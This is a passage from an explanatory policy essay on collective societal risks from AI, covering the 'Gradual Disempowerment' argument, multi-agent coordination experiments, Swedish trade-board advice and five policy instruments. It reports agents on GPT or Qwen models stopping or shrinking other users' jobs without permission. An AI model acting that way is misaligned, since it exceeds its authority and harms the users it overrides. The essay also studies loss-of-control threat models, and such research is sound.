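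ARI's proposal covers only weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. ARI says it chose these areas with developers' current testing abilities in mind, so a harm that nobody can find by testing a model is unlikely to be included, however serious it is.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a danger of this kind. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power.

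The argument starts from the fact that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI takes over this work, institutions can neglect people's interests and still function. People can still vote and choose what to buy, but these powers weaken too. Someone who has lost her wages, for instance, has less to spend.

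Changes in one area then speed up changes in the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend more on lobbying, which may bring laws that favour further automation, while AI-generated media can make the process seem normal. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Critch and Russell (2023) on why this process would be hard to stop. Companies feel pressure to automate their internal work because doing so is faster, and then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals also close faster.

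A bank that keeps its loan officers, for example, spends more and answers applicants more slowly than rivals that replace them with an AI model. Each of those rivals is acting reasonably and lawfully, and its model may work exactly as intended. A test for dangerous capabilities would find nothing wrong with the model, and officials would have no particular release to stop.

This argument is about where incentives lead, and nobody has yet measured how far the process has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The criticism is fair because AI depends on investors, power stations and chip factories, which a badly weakened society might fail to maintain. People might also notice the trend and vote against it while their votes still counted.

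### One agent each, and worse results for the group

There is experimental evidence for a much smaller version of the problem, in which AI agents each serve their own user and the result is bad for all the users. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five leading models in 77 simulated scenarios where several people shared something scarce. The people were researchers drawing on one computing budget, programmers competing to get changes merged before a deadline, patients needing urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and friends placing a joint order or booking.

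Paliskara and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the first, a single coordinator agent acted for everyone. In the other two, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another in only one of them. The researchers chose tasks that each model could do for one user, so that any difference in the results would come mainly from coordination.

The coordinator did better than separate agents with messaging in all four settings. The gap was especially large for the computing budget, where in one scenario four researchers wanted 288 million tokens of output and had 100 million between them. The table gives the average value of the finished work across the budget scenarios, as a share of the best possible result:

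| Model | Coordinator | Separate agents with messages | Separate agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Larger teams were more passive. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 82% of agents acted in teams of four, but only 25% did in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT or Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission around four to seven times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, so actions that helped the group could harm the user whose job was stopped.

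When patients told the clinic everything in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol's separate agents booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced one in 92.8% of cases, close to the coordinator's 96.8%. When the same facts came in over several calls, the agents did both in 56.9% of cases and the coordinator in 92.6%.

In the group orders, one person made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as the separate agents did. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the final order, but in a third to a half of the runs that agent ordered before the message arrived.

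The same models ran in both arrangements, so testing a model alone would not have revealed the failure. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found a related problem in groups of nine agents that had to divide themselves between two options. Agents with the same evidence tended to make the same choice, leaving capacity unused, and they needed some difference between them to avoid this. When OpenAI's Sol ran the agents, giving each one a different number raised the average number of completed tasks from 6.00 to 7.25, but giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12.

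Separate agents don't necessarily do worse than a coordinator. With clearer instructions at the clinic, Opus 5's agents succeeded in 95.3% of cases, against 84.3% for a coordinator without those instructions. The experiments are also very different from the harms described in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They involve at most a few dozen simulated users, and somebody runs the clinic's calendar and can change its rules, whereas nobody has that kind of control over the credit market or the public's trust in news.

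### Sweden's advice on existing law

*Collective Societal Risks*, a 2026 paper from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), finds that the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems fall outside the EU's rules, which mostly apply when something is illegal or clearly harms an individual. Recommendations, rankings and nudges can slowly change a whole population's behaviour, with no single incident or company to blame. Smuha made much the same argument in 2021, before the EU adopted the AI Act or the Digital Services Act.

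The board also argues that a ranking algorithm can work like a trade barrier, though no government imposed it. If shoppers mostly buy what the algorithm shows them first, a foreign company may be legally free to sell in the EU but unable to reach customers because it ranks low.

The board advises the EU to recognise collective societal risks under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and to enforce both with better access to data, better tools for assessing risk and more effective supervision. This would be quicker than negotiating a new law, which the board does not propose. The approach is most promising for very large platforms, which already have to assess their effects on elections and public debate. Closer supervision would achieve less with a bank or a small news site, because it would mostly confirm that they were obeying the law.

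### Five instruments and whom they would bind

A public authority would have the duty to monitor society-wide effects. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests tracking how much influence people still have, for example by measuring AI's share of the economy. A statistics office could publish this figure every year without accusing anyone. But the office would need records from before the change began, and publishing the figure wouldn't by itself oblige anyone to act on it.

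A data access rule would apply to the companies that hold the records. The Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, and a similar rule could cover AI developers. Privacy is a serious obstacle because the records include people's conversations. The records may also cover too short a period. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to catch misuse, and says that even this strains its relations with customers. A researcher studying how trust in news declined over five years would need much older records, or summaries that the company had prepared during that time.

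Duties on agent platforms would apply to whoever runs the shared calendar, budget or shopping cart. Paliskara and colleagues tested one possible rule, which blocked an agent from placing a group order until it had read its waiting messages. When they reran orders that had previously failed, Opus 5's agents honoured the request 73.1% of the time with the block and 45.5% without it. A law could require a check like this without deciding which model was at fault. But each setting seems to need its own fix. Putting one agent in charge helped a great deal with the computing budget but made almost no difference to group orders. Agents may also meet in places that nobody built for them, such as the wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, and it would be strange to impose these duties on the wiki's owner.

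In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues propose a progressive tax on companies' revenue from AI, partly to pay for keeping people involved in important sectors. A tax suits harms with no clear addressee because it needs no proof that a particular company caused a particular harm. It does need a definition of revenue from AI, and a bank that uses both a chatbot and loan officers could argue for years about how much of its profit came from the chatbot. The proposal is also in tension with the paper's own argument, because a government that lives on taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens' work.

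With public adaptation funding, the state would be the addressee and would pay the people or institutions that need to adjust. Executive Order 14409 already does something like this for cyberattacks. It directs agencies to make defensive tools available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws. But the order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

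A government could use the same approach for lending by guaranteeing loans to people with irregular work whom automated systems refuse. They would get credit without anyone having to prove which bank or model had refused them. Taxpayers would carry the risk, though, and banks would have less reason to change how they lend. It is harder to say what the government should fund to restore trust in news. The government could pay for local reporters, but readers who already doubt official warnings may not believe journalists paid by the government.
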